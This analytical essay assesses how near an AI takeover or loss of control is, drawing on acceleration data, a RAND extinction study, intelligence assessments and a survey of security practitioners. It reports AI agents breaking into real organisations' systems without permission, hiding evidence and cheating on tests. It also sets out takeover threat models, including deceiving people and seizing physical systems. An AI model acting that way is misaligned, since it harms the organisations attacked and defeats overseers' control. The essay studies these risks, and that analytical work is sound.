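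A doubled pace could be a step towards an explosion or a one-off gain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier acceleration of 90 percent across the industry, which began in April 2024 and roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length. The pace then stayed at the new level, and the acceleration can be explained without AI systems doing research. METR likewise thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed much of the faster pace in late 2025.

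Whether a feedback loop runs away depends on how large each round of improvement is compared with the one before. If an improvement speeds up research enough to bring a second one 0.6 times as large, and each later improvement is also 0.6 times the one before it, the total levels off at 2.5 times the first improvement. If the ratio is 0.9, the total levels off at ten times the first. If the ratio is 1 or more, the total grows without limit until the developer runs out of something else, such as chips, electricity or data. In this simple picture, Cunningham and colleagues' finding corresponds to a ratio below 1.

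METR measured the current speed, which does not reveal the ratio. It saw no significant bottleneck that would halt progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. In September, Christiano put the chance of sustained acceleration at 50 percent. By his second lecture he had raised it to about two thirds, based on data in which he had low confidence.

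Some of his other evidence is about how quickly a field can change once AI becomes good at it. He cited a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems did around 40 percent of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2 percent a year earlier. He also argued that mathematics had advanced more in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning (the field that builds AI models) went the same way. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he acknowledged that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and that its researchers are shorter of computing power. The shortage matters a good deal because testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks on thousands of chips, whereas a proof only needs to be checked.

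Others have used the trend to estimate when full automation could arrive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

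Such projections depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Anthropic's share went from 1 percent or less to 26 percent in six months. Adding 25 points every six months would bring it to 51 percent in February 2027 and to 100 percent a year later. If the share instead follows an S-shaped curve, with the odds growing by the same factor every six months, it reaches about 92 percent by February 2027. Two data points are too few to show which path is right, and neither path accounts for the possibility that the last part of the work is much harder than the rest. In mid-November Mowshowitz, one of the most alarmed commentators, wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year but also might not.

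### Could a takeover succeed?

Many sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that it could defeat everyone else. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise without limit. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that a later model will be more intelligent still, and that models will eventually surpass humans. He says his argument requires nothing more philosophical than that.

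Alexander answers the objection to ranking intelligence well, but Pinker's point about experiment is still a reason to expect delay. To build a new weapon, an AI system would have to test it, and tests take time, use materials and may attract attention. A takeover within six months is therefore less plausible than one within ten years.

Physical obstacles are also the subject of a 2025 study by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND. They asked whether AI could drive humanity extinct through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but they judged that it would be immensely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places. An AI system would need four things to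 finish the job:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over physical systems such as factories or weapons
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it, or failed to notice

The study is a strong answer to the claim that AI will soon kill everybody, but a weaker one to Christiano, whose definition of a takeover requires only the second and fourth items in some form. A system that ruled through people would not have to survive without them, since they could keep the power stations running. It also would not need to hunt down survivors on remote islands.

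An AI attempting a takeover would still have difficulty controlling physical systems. Armies, police forces and power companies employ people who can refuse orders and pull out cables. Christiano argues in his second lecture that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds, partly because a country that switched off its AI systems would be at a disadvantage against rivals that kept theirs. This argument becomes more persuasive as AI takes over more work, but it is less persuasive about 2027, when most institutions could probably still function without AI.

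Mowshowitz identified another point of disagreement in his notes on Christiano's interview with Patel. Christiano said that an incident like the one at Hugging Face could be hard to recover from if it involved a far more powerful model. Mowshowitz agrees but suspects that many people do not, and he lists ways in which such an incident might end well. The system might stop seeking control once it has its reward, it might calculate that the risk of being caught is too high, or its developers might notice in time. Any of these could keep a system that cheats on a test from going on to rule a country, and Christiano's coin flip is, in effect, an estimate that they would fail to prevent a takeover about half the time.

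Patel also asked why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Revenue is an imperfect measure of progress because customers take time to adopt new models and companies may not have released their best ones. But a system close to overpowering governments should be extremely useful to businesses, so if revenue growth stayed slow, that would be a reason to doubt that AI is so capable.

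### How near is it?

Minor losses of control are already happening. In 2026, AI agents at two leading companies broke into the systems of real organisations without permission, even though the agents were not superintelligent.

Incidents have shown that AI systems have some of the capabilities a takeover would require, including hacking, coordination among hundreds of agents and attempts to hide the evidence. Nobody has shown that AI could hold power against a government that was trying to take it back. The systems that might attempt a takeover are direct descendants of ones now running, but developing them depends on an acceleration in AI progress that has only just begun to show up in the data. By the analysts' criteria, a takeover is therefore plausible but has no estimated date. Someone who expects the feedback loop behind that acceleration to fizzle out could reasonably call a takeover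 speculative, because it would require much better models than today's.

Christiano gives dates, and a 4 to 10 percent chance of catastrophe within a year would be intolerable in any other industry. But the figures are one well-informed person's judgement, and he says they don't come from a model, so an intelligence agency would have to attach low confidence to them. The signs that would justify raising the figures are fairly clear: agents that work against their overseers when no test score is at stake, agents that keep resources after a task ends, or a second doubling in the pace of research within months of the first.

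His argument that there is little time to act needs less evidence, because it holds even if a takeover next year is quite unlikely. He told Patel that it was urgent to find out whether AI able to overthrow a government was three, six or 12 months away. He wants companies to pause improvements to frontier AI until their security and methods of control catch up. Security has to come early, because a company that stopped work on a dangerous model could still have it stolen. The thief might be less careful, and the company would then be under pressure to resume work.

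## What do intelligence agencies and security practitioners conclude?

Intelligence agencies and surveys pool the judgement of many people, whereas Paul Christiano's estimates are his alone. But they ask different questions, about periods ranging from one year to fifty. Most of their public conclusions are milder than his, partly for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### The Annual Threat Assessment

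U.S. law requires American intelligence agencies to report on worldwide threats every year. In its March 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) focused on "the most direct, serious threats to the U.S. primarily during the next year", using information available on 14 March. Its top concerns for the American homeland were organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction, and did not include AI.

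The agencies gave AI about a page, in a chapter that also covers quantum computing, and focused mostly on which country leads. They wrote that leadership gives the United States a first-mover advantage and that China, the most capable competitor, aims to take the lead by 2030. They noted that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, and that it could help design weapons, affect cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They raised human control twice, writing that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and that careful engineering must reduce the risk of AI autonomy before anyone deploys these applications broadly.

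The agencies did not attach a likelihood or a level of confidence to any of this. They were much more definite on other subjects. They assessed that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, and they projected that the missiles threatening the American homeland would increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Readers will be able to check both of those judgements, but not a statement that human control is essential, because it is advice.

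The parts on cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI. For cyber attacks, that omission soon looked out of date, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the British simulated attack the following month, and by June the Five Eyes cyber agencies were warning of "months".

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, went further than the written assessment when she presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee. In her opening statement for ODNI (2026), she said that AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain", but not by how much or when. Her example was an August 2025 extortion campaign in which attackers used an AI tool against governments, healthcare, emergency services and religious institutions. She also spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", which is closer to a warning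 about loss of control than anything in the written chapter on AI, though "may" leaves the likelihood open.

### Does AI only magnify existing threats?

In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Klippenstein (2026) used the assessment to argue that the public debate has lost touch with reality. He wrote that, in the agencies' view, AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there". He quoted three sentences from the assessment and said they were everything the agencies had to say about AI's dangers.

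He is right that the chapter on AI does not mention extinction, superintelligence or a machine uprising. His reading also fits the agencies' account of warfare, in which AI speeds up familiar activities.

But two of his three quotations are about keeping people in control of AI and the risk of AI autonomy. A machine that acts against its operators' wishes is a new kind of problem rather than a faster version of an old one. The three sentences are also not the sum total, because he left out the passages on China and on targeting.

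The idea that AI magnifies other threats comes more from two other documents he cited. In autumn 2024, two years before his article, the Department of Homeland Security wrote that AI was "adding layers of complexity to the threats we face". But one of the five problems it listed, people breaking a model's safety controls or poisoning its training data, could not have existed before AI. Researchers at RAND wrote that one can think of AI as adding "entropy and chaos to already-wicked problems". This supports his view better, although they offered it as a way of thinking about AI, not as a finding that AI can only magnify other threats.

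Inferring much from what the agencies left out is also risky. They were choosing the most serious threats for roughly the year to March 2027, so they could have thought an AI catastrophe in 2035 quite likely and still not mentioned it. The omission shows only that, on the evidence they had before Mythos, they did not publicly rank such a catastrophe among the leading dangers of that year.

### A "failure of imagination"

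The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) looks much further ahead, to the threats of the next 25 years. Members of both parties spent a year examining whether the intelligence agencies are equipped for them, the committee said when it released the review on 31 August. About a tenth of the review's roughly 56 pages concerns AI, according to Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)*.

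International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) quotes a passage in which the committee wrote that AI tools have helped adversaries carry out sophisticated cyber operations, produce propaganda rapidly and gather information in minutes, with little cost or training. This is a claim about harm already under way, and it describes the kind of magnifying Klippenstein had in mind.

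The same article opens with the much more dramatic claim that a failure of imagination about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster on the scale of 9/11. The 9/11 Commission used "failure of imagination" to describe the government's inability to take an unfamiliar threat seriously. In the article, the comparison with AI comes from a witness, Benjamin Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, who told the committee that AI presents "in its own way, a similar kind of challenge". He concluded that the United States should keep investing in AI and deny it to China.

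The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, also used the phrase, according to IANS (2026). He added that the next strategic attack "may not involve hijacked airplanes". But the committee's list of emerging dangers includes AI, drones, biological threats, attacks on the electricity grid and economic coercion, so his remark was not specifically about AI.

The "failure of imagination" argument is a good reason to study threats that have no precedent, but it is not evidence that a particular threat is near, because people could make the same argument about any disaster that has not happened yet.

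The committee's own history also includes a different kind of failure. In December 2009 a passenger tried to set off a device on an aircraft approaching Detroit. Analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center already had access to information about him, but nobody connected it. With AI, a failure to connect and act on warning signs seems more likely than a failure to imagine the danger, because officials have been imagining AI disasters in public for years.

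### The heads of the CIA and MI5

On 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* describes the remark as a tacit defence of government policy. Less than three weeks earlier, the US government had used an export control to force Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Critics said such orders amounted to a licensing scheme.

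The comparison with nuclear weapons helps explain why a government might restrict who gets a model, but it is poor in most other ways. A nuclear weapon is very hard to make and has no civilian use, whereas a model has many civilian uses and a thief can copy its weights in minutes. Ratcliffe gave no probability or date, and he was speaking at a technology company's conference, where the standards for intelligence analysis do not apply. His speech is good evidence of the CIA's priorities. He said that tracking emerging technologies had been his highest priority since he took office, "right up there with China", and that the agency was reorganising around cyber security.

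Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, had been more careful in his annual speech in October 2025. He said MI5 needed to consider possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that evade human oversight and control, but stressed that he was not forecasting the plot of a Hollywood film. AI might never intend harm, he said, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

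McCallum's remarks were notable because security services usually target people who intend harm, and he did not require intent, at least for deciding what to study. But he was speaking of the years ahead and didn't say how likely the risk was, so his remarks are evidence that MI5 thought the risk was worth preparing for, not that it thought the risk was near.

### The International AI Safety Report

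The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the closest thing to a scientific consensus on the subject. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. It summarises the research for governments without recommending policies.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI in cyber operations. It also noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models as a precaution against their use in developing biological weapons. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was.

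Those findings predate Mythos and the summer's break-ins. The judgement on loss of control still holds for a takeover, but not for the minor losses of control since then. The most detailed survey of security practitioners has the same problem of definition.

### A survey of 111 practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of national security practitioners conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The survey received 111 completed responses from 350 invitations between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, half of them for at least ten years. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and White House officials.

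A minority of respondents had a background in intelligence. Among those with government experience, 21 percent had served in an intelligence agency and 47 percent in the Defense Department. More than half of all respondents gave technology or technology policy as a primary area of expertise, while 16 percent gave intelligence.

The practitioners surveyed tended to worry more about people misusing AI than about people losing control to it. When asked to pick the three greatest AI threats to national security, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second, at 51 percent. People gradually ceding control to AI systems tied for third with security flaws in those systems, at 39 percent each.

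Their answers on particular weapons were fairly close to what tests and incidents suggest. Of the 42 people who answered the cyber security section, 57 percent expected AI to tilt the balance towards attackers, although 88 percent also expected it to improve defence significantly. In the section on chemical and biological weapons, about two thirds thought AI was already raising the risk from biological weapons or would within a few years. They mostly claimed that the capability was near and gave no date for an attack.

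The median respondent expected AI to reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. The median date for advancing from there to superintelligence was 2038, but twenty respondents thought that would never happen.

### A one-in-three chance of losing control?

Respondents were sharply divided over the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, but half of the answers lay between 15 and 75 percent, and they clustered towards both ends instead of around the median.

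The figure is less alarming as a yearly rate. If the risk is the same every year, 33 percent over ten years is about 4 percent a year. An answer of 15 percent becomes 1.6 percent a year, and an answer of 75 percent becomes 13 percent. If the risk instead doubles every year, 33 percent over the decade means only 0.04 percent in the first year. The survey had no question about how the risk was spread over the decade, so its results don't show whether a loss of control is imminent.

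A bigger difficulty is that it is unclear what respondents thought they were predicting. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues described the question but did not print its exact wording. "AI operates outside human control" could mean a group of agents that break out of a test for a weekend, or machines that nobody can ever switch off. The prediction came true in the first sense with the attack on Hugging Face, before most of the respondents' forecasts had been published, but nothing has happened that would fit the second. If respondents were split between these readings, that would help explain why their answers bunched at both ends.

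Their other answers suggest that many had something short of a catastrophe in mind. Only 26 percent saw a 10 percent or greater chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Most gave a lower figure, commonly between 1 and 5 percent, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

If a respondent answered 33 percent for loss of control within ten years and 3 percent for a catastrophe by 2050, and the yearly risk of losing control stayed constant, the chance of losing control by 2050 would be about 61 percent. Even if every catastrophe followed a loss of control, only about one loss of control in twenty would kill 10 million people. That view is coherent but very different from Christiano's, because he thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people.

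### The 61 percent

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. They reported that 61 percent of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe "at or above" their own limit. In a foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, shortened this to "a majority of respondents".

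That is a misreading, because only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. The 61 percent is about 34 of those 56, or 31 percent of everyone surveyed. Many of the others declined to name a limit or said they were too uncertain.

Even among the 56, only 45 percent put their estimate of the risk in a higher range than the limit they would accept. Another 16 percent put both in the same range. Because respondents chose ranges, such as 1 to 5 percent, instead of exact figures, we can't tell which of the two was larger for this group. The results therefore do not support the appendix chart's caption, "Most experts place the AI-catastrophe risk above their own acceptable threshold".

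The result also depends as much on how much risk people would accept as on how much they expected. The largest group, 35 percent, set its limit below 1 percent. Someone who sees a 2 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050 and would accept only half a percent counts towards the 61 percent. A 2 percent chance over more than two decades may be a good reason to act, but it doesn't indicate an imminent threat.

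### How far can one trust the survey?

The institute invited people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so the sample is not representative. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it probably overrepresents people who already saw AI as an important policy issue. All the respondents were American, and 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the survey and was a partner in it. The institute also hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The funding does not show that anyone altered the results, and the detailed account of the methods makes the errors in presentation fairly easy to find. But those errors mostly exaggerate the respondents' concern. For example, the foreword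 describes their preferred balance between speed and safety as already "tilted toward caution", although 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed, a difference of about three people.

Respondents also seem to have had trouble with the probabilities. For the questions about timing, they had to give the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of the event. Nineteen of the 111 put the dates in an impossible order. Respondents may be poor forecasters even if they know a great deal about security.

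The survey's timing may matter more than any of this. It closed on 15 July, before OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July and Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins on 30 July. Respondents were therefore not reacting to these incidents, apart from any who had heard rumours, although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss them next to the results, which could suggest otherwise. A survey held in the autumn might well have produced higher figures.

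The respondents' comments on institutions are more useful than their numbers, because many of the respondents had worked in those institutions. They said the government can't test AI systems independently and has no agreed way to decide how to respond to a warning sign of lost control. Fifty-nine percent named the speed of response among the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. If they are right, any defence will take longer to prepare than it appears from outside, which strengthens the claim that time to act is short.

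### Other expert panels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that their respondents' timelines were close to those of professional forecasters. One of their two comparisons was with forecasts on the site Metaculus for "weakly general" AI, which is much easier to achieve than human-level ability in every domain.

A better comparison is with the panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the survey's four authors work. In April and May 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 2047. The practitioners' date of 2032 is 15 to 18 years earlier, although the two groups answered at nearly the same time.

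The definitions explain some of the gap. The institute's panel considered AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the practitioners considered AI at "human level", which is more open to interpretation. But the institute has also warned that, judging by recent benchmarks, its median expert seems to be underestimating progress. The actual date may well fall between the two medians. Both are years away, so neither supports the claim that AGI will arrive within months.

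Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who makes them. In a tournament that the same institute ran in 2022, specialists put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12 percent, while superforecasters put it at about 2 percent. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates barely converged. Specialists know more about the technology but may have chosen the field because it worried them. Superforecasters have a better record on questions that resolve within a few years, though that may be little help in forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

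A 2026 study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 international experts which AI risks deserve priority. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the experts placed information and national security among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risk over the next five years, so this broader group shared some of the practitioners' concerns. But the ranking does not show whether the most vulnerable sector has a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of serious harm, and opinions tend to converge in Delphi studies even when the evidence is thin.

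### Why the answers differ

| Source | Question | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Intelligence Community | What are the most serious threats to the United States? | Mainly the next year | AI is not among the top concerns for the homeland, and no likelihood is given for its risks |
| House Intelligence Committee | Are the intelligence agencies ready for new threats? | 25 years | AI already helps adversaries and is one of several emerging dangers |
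| CIA director | How powerful are frontier models? | The present | "Akin to digital nuclear weapons" |
| Head of MI5 | What should the service prepare for? | The years ahead | Autonomous AI is a possible future risk |
| International AI Safety Report | What does the research show? | The present and recent trends | Misuse is happening, and systems can't yet cause a full loss of control |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Will AI operate outside human control? | Ten years | Median of 33 percent, with wide disagreement |
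| Forecasting Research Institute | When will AGI arrive? | To 2100 | Experts' median is 2050, if it arrives by then |
| MIT Delphi study | Which sectors are most vulnerable? | Five years | Information and national security are among the top three |

The Annual Threat Assessment and the practitioners' median disagree less than they appear to, because they cover different periods. An agency choosing the most direct threats of the next 12 months could reasonably leave out something with a yearly chance of about 4 percent, so both can be right.

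American intelligence agencies mainly watch foreign governments, terrorists and criminals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company running its own test, so an assessment of foreign threats would probably have missed them however good its analysts were. The order of topics in the assessment is also partly political. Gabbard told the senators that it follows the priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy, which is one reason migration and drugs come first. The prominence of AI in the assessment is therefore a weak guide to how worried the analysts were.

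The agencies may also know things they can't publish, and they offered policymakers more detail in a classified setting. Secret intelligence is most useful for judging intent, such as whether a hostile state plans to use AI against a power grid. It adds much less about how models behave, because AI companies and the people who test their systems hold the best evidence on that. The agencies' silence is therefore somewhat reassuring about a planned attack in the year to March 2027, but hardly reassuring about loss of control.

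## Is the alarm inflated, and what does an error cost?

Officials and experts have exaggerated threats before, and they may be doing so with AI. Political scientists call this threat inflation. In their edited book *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer define it as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify.

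### The Iraq test

Chaim Kaufmann listed four signs of threat inflation in a 2004 article on how the Bush administration sold the invasion of Iraq:

- claims that go beyond anything disinterested experts find plausible
- worst-case claims on many questions that have little to do with one another
- a double standard for evidence, favouring whatever makes the threat look worse
- circular reasoning

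The case for war had all four. Officials treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions. They told the public that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were suitable only for enriching uranium, although the government's own centrifuge experts thought the tubes were for rockets. President Bush did not claim that an attack was imminent, and in his 2003 State of the Union address he mocked the idea of waiting until one was.

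Parts of the AI debate fit this pattern. Senator Warner's claim that Mythos broke into almost all classified systems went well beyond what the official who spoke to the Associated Press would support. Some people also apply a double standard when they count a model's bad behaviour in a test as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something.

But Kaufmann blamed the failure of public debate largely on the White House's control of secret intelligence, and that explanation mostly doesn't apply to AI. Much of the alarm comes from outside government, independent laboratories can test many of the claims, and the Trump administration has usually resisted new rules.

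An inflated threat is also hard to recognise at the time. In 2002 most Western intelligence services believed that Iraq had some chemical or biological weapons, so a sceptic who consulted an expert with no stake in the matter would often have heard the same mistaken view.

Officials can also underrate a threat. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. On 6 August the president's daily intelligence brief included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". CIA officers had known since early 2000 that one of the future hijackers held an American visa, but they did not put him on a watch list until late August 2001. These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did among hundreds of others. Still, the same agencies underrated one threat and overrated another within about 18 months, so past inflation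 does not reliably predict which mistake they will make next.

### Cyber doom

In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins extended the comparison with Iraq to cyber security. They complained that advocates of a larger government role warned of blackouts and crashing aircraft but offered little public evidence and implied that the rest was secret. These advocates also grouped espionage, petty crime and attacks on power grids together, so evidence of one threat could be mistaken for evidence of the others. Brito and Watkins suspected that a "cyber-industrial complex" of contractors and agencies benefited from the alarm, and they asked the government to declassify its evidence.

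Serious attacks did follow. Hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in December 2015, and the NotPetya malware of 2017 caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate. Neglecting defences because of the article would have been a mistake. But Brito and Watkins had asked for evidence without promising safety, and the mass deaths in the scenarios they criticised have not occurred.

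Their complaint applies fairly well to the Five Eyes letter of June 2026, which cited no incident. It applies less well to claims about AI-enabled cyber attacks in general, because the AI Security Institute publishes its test results and several governments have described break-ins.

### What calling something a security threat does

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde examined the effect of calling an issue a matter of security. A speaker presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a state, and claims the right to respond with exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue moves out of ordinary politics, where opponents can bargain and object. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called this securitisation, and they generally preferred to move issues back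 into ordinary politics.

Hinton's request to Congress for safeguards stays within ordinary politics, while the proposal to sabotage a rival's data centres comes close to full securitisation.

The theory explains how calling something a threat can affect people's decisions, but it can't establish whether the threat is real. Some emergencies justify exceptional measures. Few people object to quarantine during an Ebola outbreak, for example. In practice, the theory is useful for getting people to ask which ordinary rule a speaker wants to set aside, and for how long.

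### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm?

AI companies have commercial reasons to sound alarmed. Alarm advertises their products and can lead to safety rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" before attacks become far more widespread. It recommends, among other things, that defenders use AI, which OpenAI sells.

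Some people also have a financial interest in reassurance. Government restrictions would hurt developers that want to release models quickly, investors who have paid for data centres and security researchers who need powerful models.

Anthropic's position in June 2026 shows that the same company can have an interest in both playing up and playing down the danger of its models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. When the government restricted that model and its public version, Fable 5, Anthropic argued that the flaws that had worried officials were minor. Both claims suited the company, but they are compatible, because the first is about Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards and the second is about a particular way around Fable 5's safeguards.

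A company that profits from warning about a threat may still be right about it. Claims that hurt the speaker deserve more trust, such as Anthropic's admission that its models had broken into three real organisations.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed the fullest alternative to the alarmed view. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. It distinguishes between inventing a better model, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because hospitals, banks and armies have to test new tools, retrain staff and change procedures, and they move more slowly the more dangerous the task is.

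They think people can stay in control through familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and giving a system only the access it needs. They call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether it is above zero. Because drastic measures against it could themselves do harm, they prefer policies that make society more resilient whatever happens. Klippenstein reached a broadly similar view from intelligence documents, that AI magnifies existing threats.

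Narayanan and Kapoor's point about misuse is especially relevant to cyber attacks. A model asked to write a marketing email usually has no information showing whether a business or a fraudster will send it. They therefore consider later defences, such as email filters, more reliable than model refusals.

The argument's weakness is that attackers do not adopt technology the way hospitals do. The people behind the autonomous attacks of autumn 2026 had no procurement rules to follow and no patients to protect. AI companies also adopt their own tools quickly, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled suggests that this quick adoption already affects the pace of invention.

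Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their disagreement with the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In a joint statement in November 2025, both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal, and that nobody had solved alignment. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI was likely. The normal-technology view is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden upheaval, but it is much less reassuring to someone who already expects strong AGI soon.

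### Ranking observable harms first

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already visible. He separates observable risks (lost jobs, bias and the concentration of power in a few companies) from speculative ones (misaligned superintelligence and AI that repeatedly improves itself). He argues that mixing the two sends money and attention to threats that nobody can yet design rules for, and lets dominant companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety.

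He is right that vivid future risks can draw attention away from duller present ones. But his ranking is based less firmly on observation than it looks. His figure of more than 300 million jobs "at risk" is a forecast of exposure, not a count of jobs lost. AI-enabled cyber attacks and biological weapons, the cases in which governments most need help, also fit neither of his two levels. Tests have shown part of the capability for these, and the rest is uncertain.

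El Louadi also argues that AI progress is becoming more expensive. He compares annual research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used test, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the maximum score is 100, so gains must shrink as models approach it, even if the models are improving faster than ever.

El Louadi's best evidence is that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea. But for most of that time no machine could do AI research, so an explosion was impossible whether or not Good was right, and only the recent years are informative. El Louadi's evidence ends in November 2025, a year before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic. That acceleration is not an explosion, but it weakens his claim that the record contains no sign of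 one.

### The evidence dilemma

El Louadi wants governments to give priority to harms they can already observe. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, described the drawback of this approach as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may waste effort on a threat that never appears or a measure that doesn't work, but if they wait for strong evidence, the threat may arrive before they have a defence.

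A simple rule can help when the quantities are known. Suppose a measure costs C and would certainly prevent a loss L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. The measure is worth buying if C is less than the expected loss, p × L, which is the same as p being greater than C/L. If the measure costs $200 million and the loss would be $10 billion, about as much as NotPetya caused, the threshold is 2 percent, so the measure is worth buying even if a government is 97 percent sure that the loss won't happen.

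Sceptics and alarmists both tend to overlook that a 3 percent chance of an attack is enough to justify this measure, even though the attack is unlikely. However, the rule has several weaknesses.

The measure may remove only a share e of the danger. The threshold then becomes C/(e × L), which rises quickly as the measure becomes less effective.

| Share of the danger removed | Probability needed to justify the cost |
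|---|---|
| All of it | 2% |
| Half | 4% |
| A quarter | 8% |
| One twentieth | 40% |

**The loss may have no limit.** If L is human extinction, and someone values every life that might have followed, C/L is practically zero. The rule then justifies any measure with the slightest chance of helping. It can't help anyone choose between opposite measures, because it justifies both halting AI because AI might kill everyone and speeding it up because AI might stop a pandemic that would.

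**The probability may be a guess.** Suppose nine advisers put the chance of an attack at 0.1 percent and a tenth puts it at 30 percent. Their average is about 3.1 percent, which is above the threshold, so the most alarmed adviser has effectively made the decision alone. An adviser who knows this has an incentive to exaggerate.

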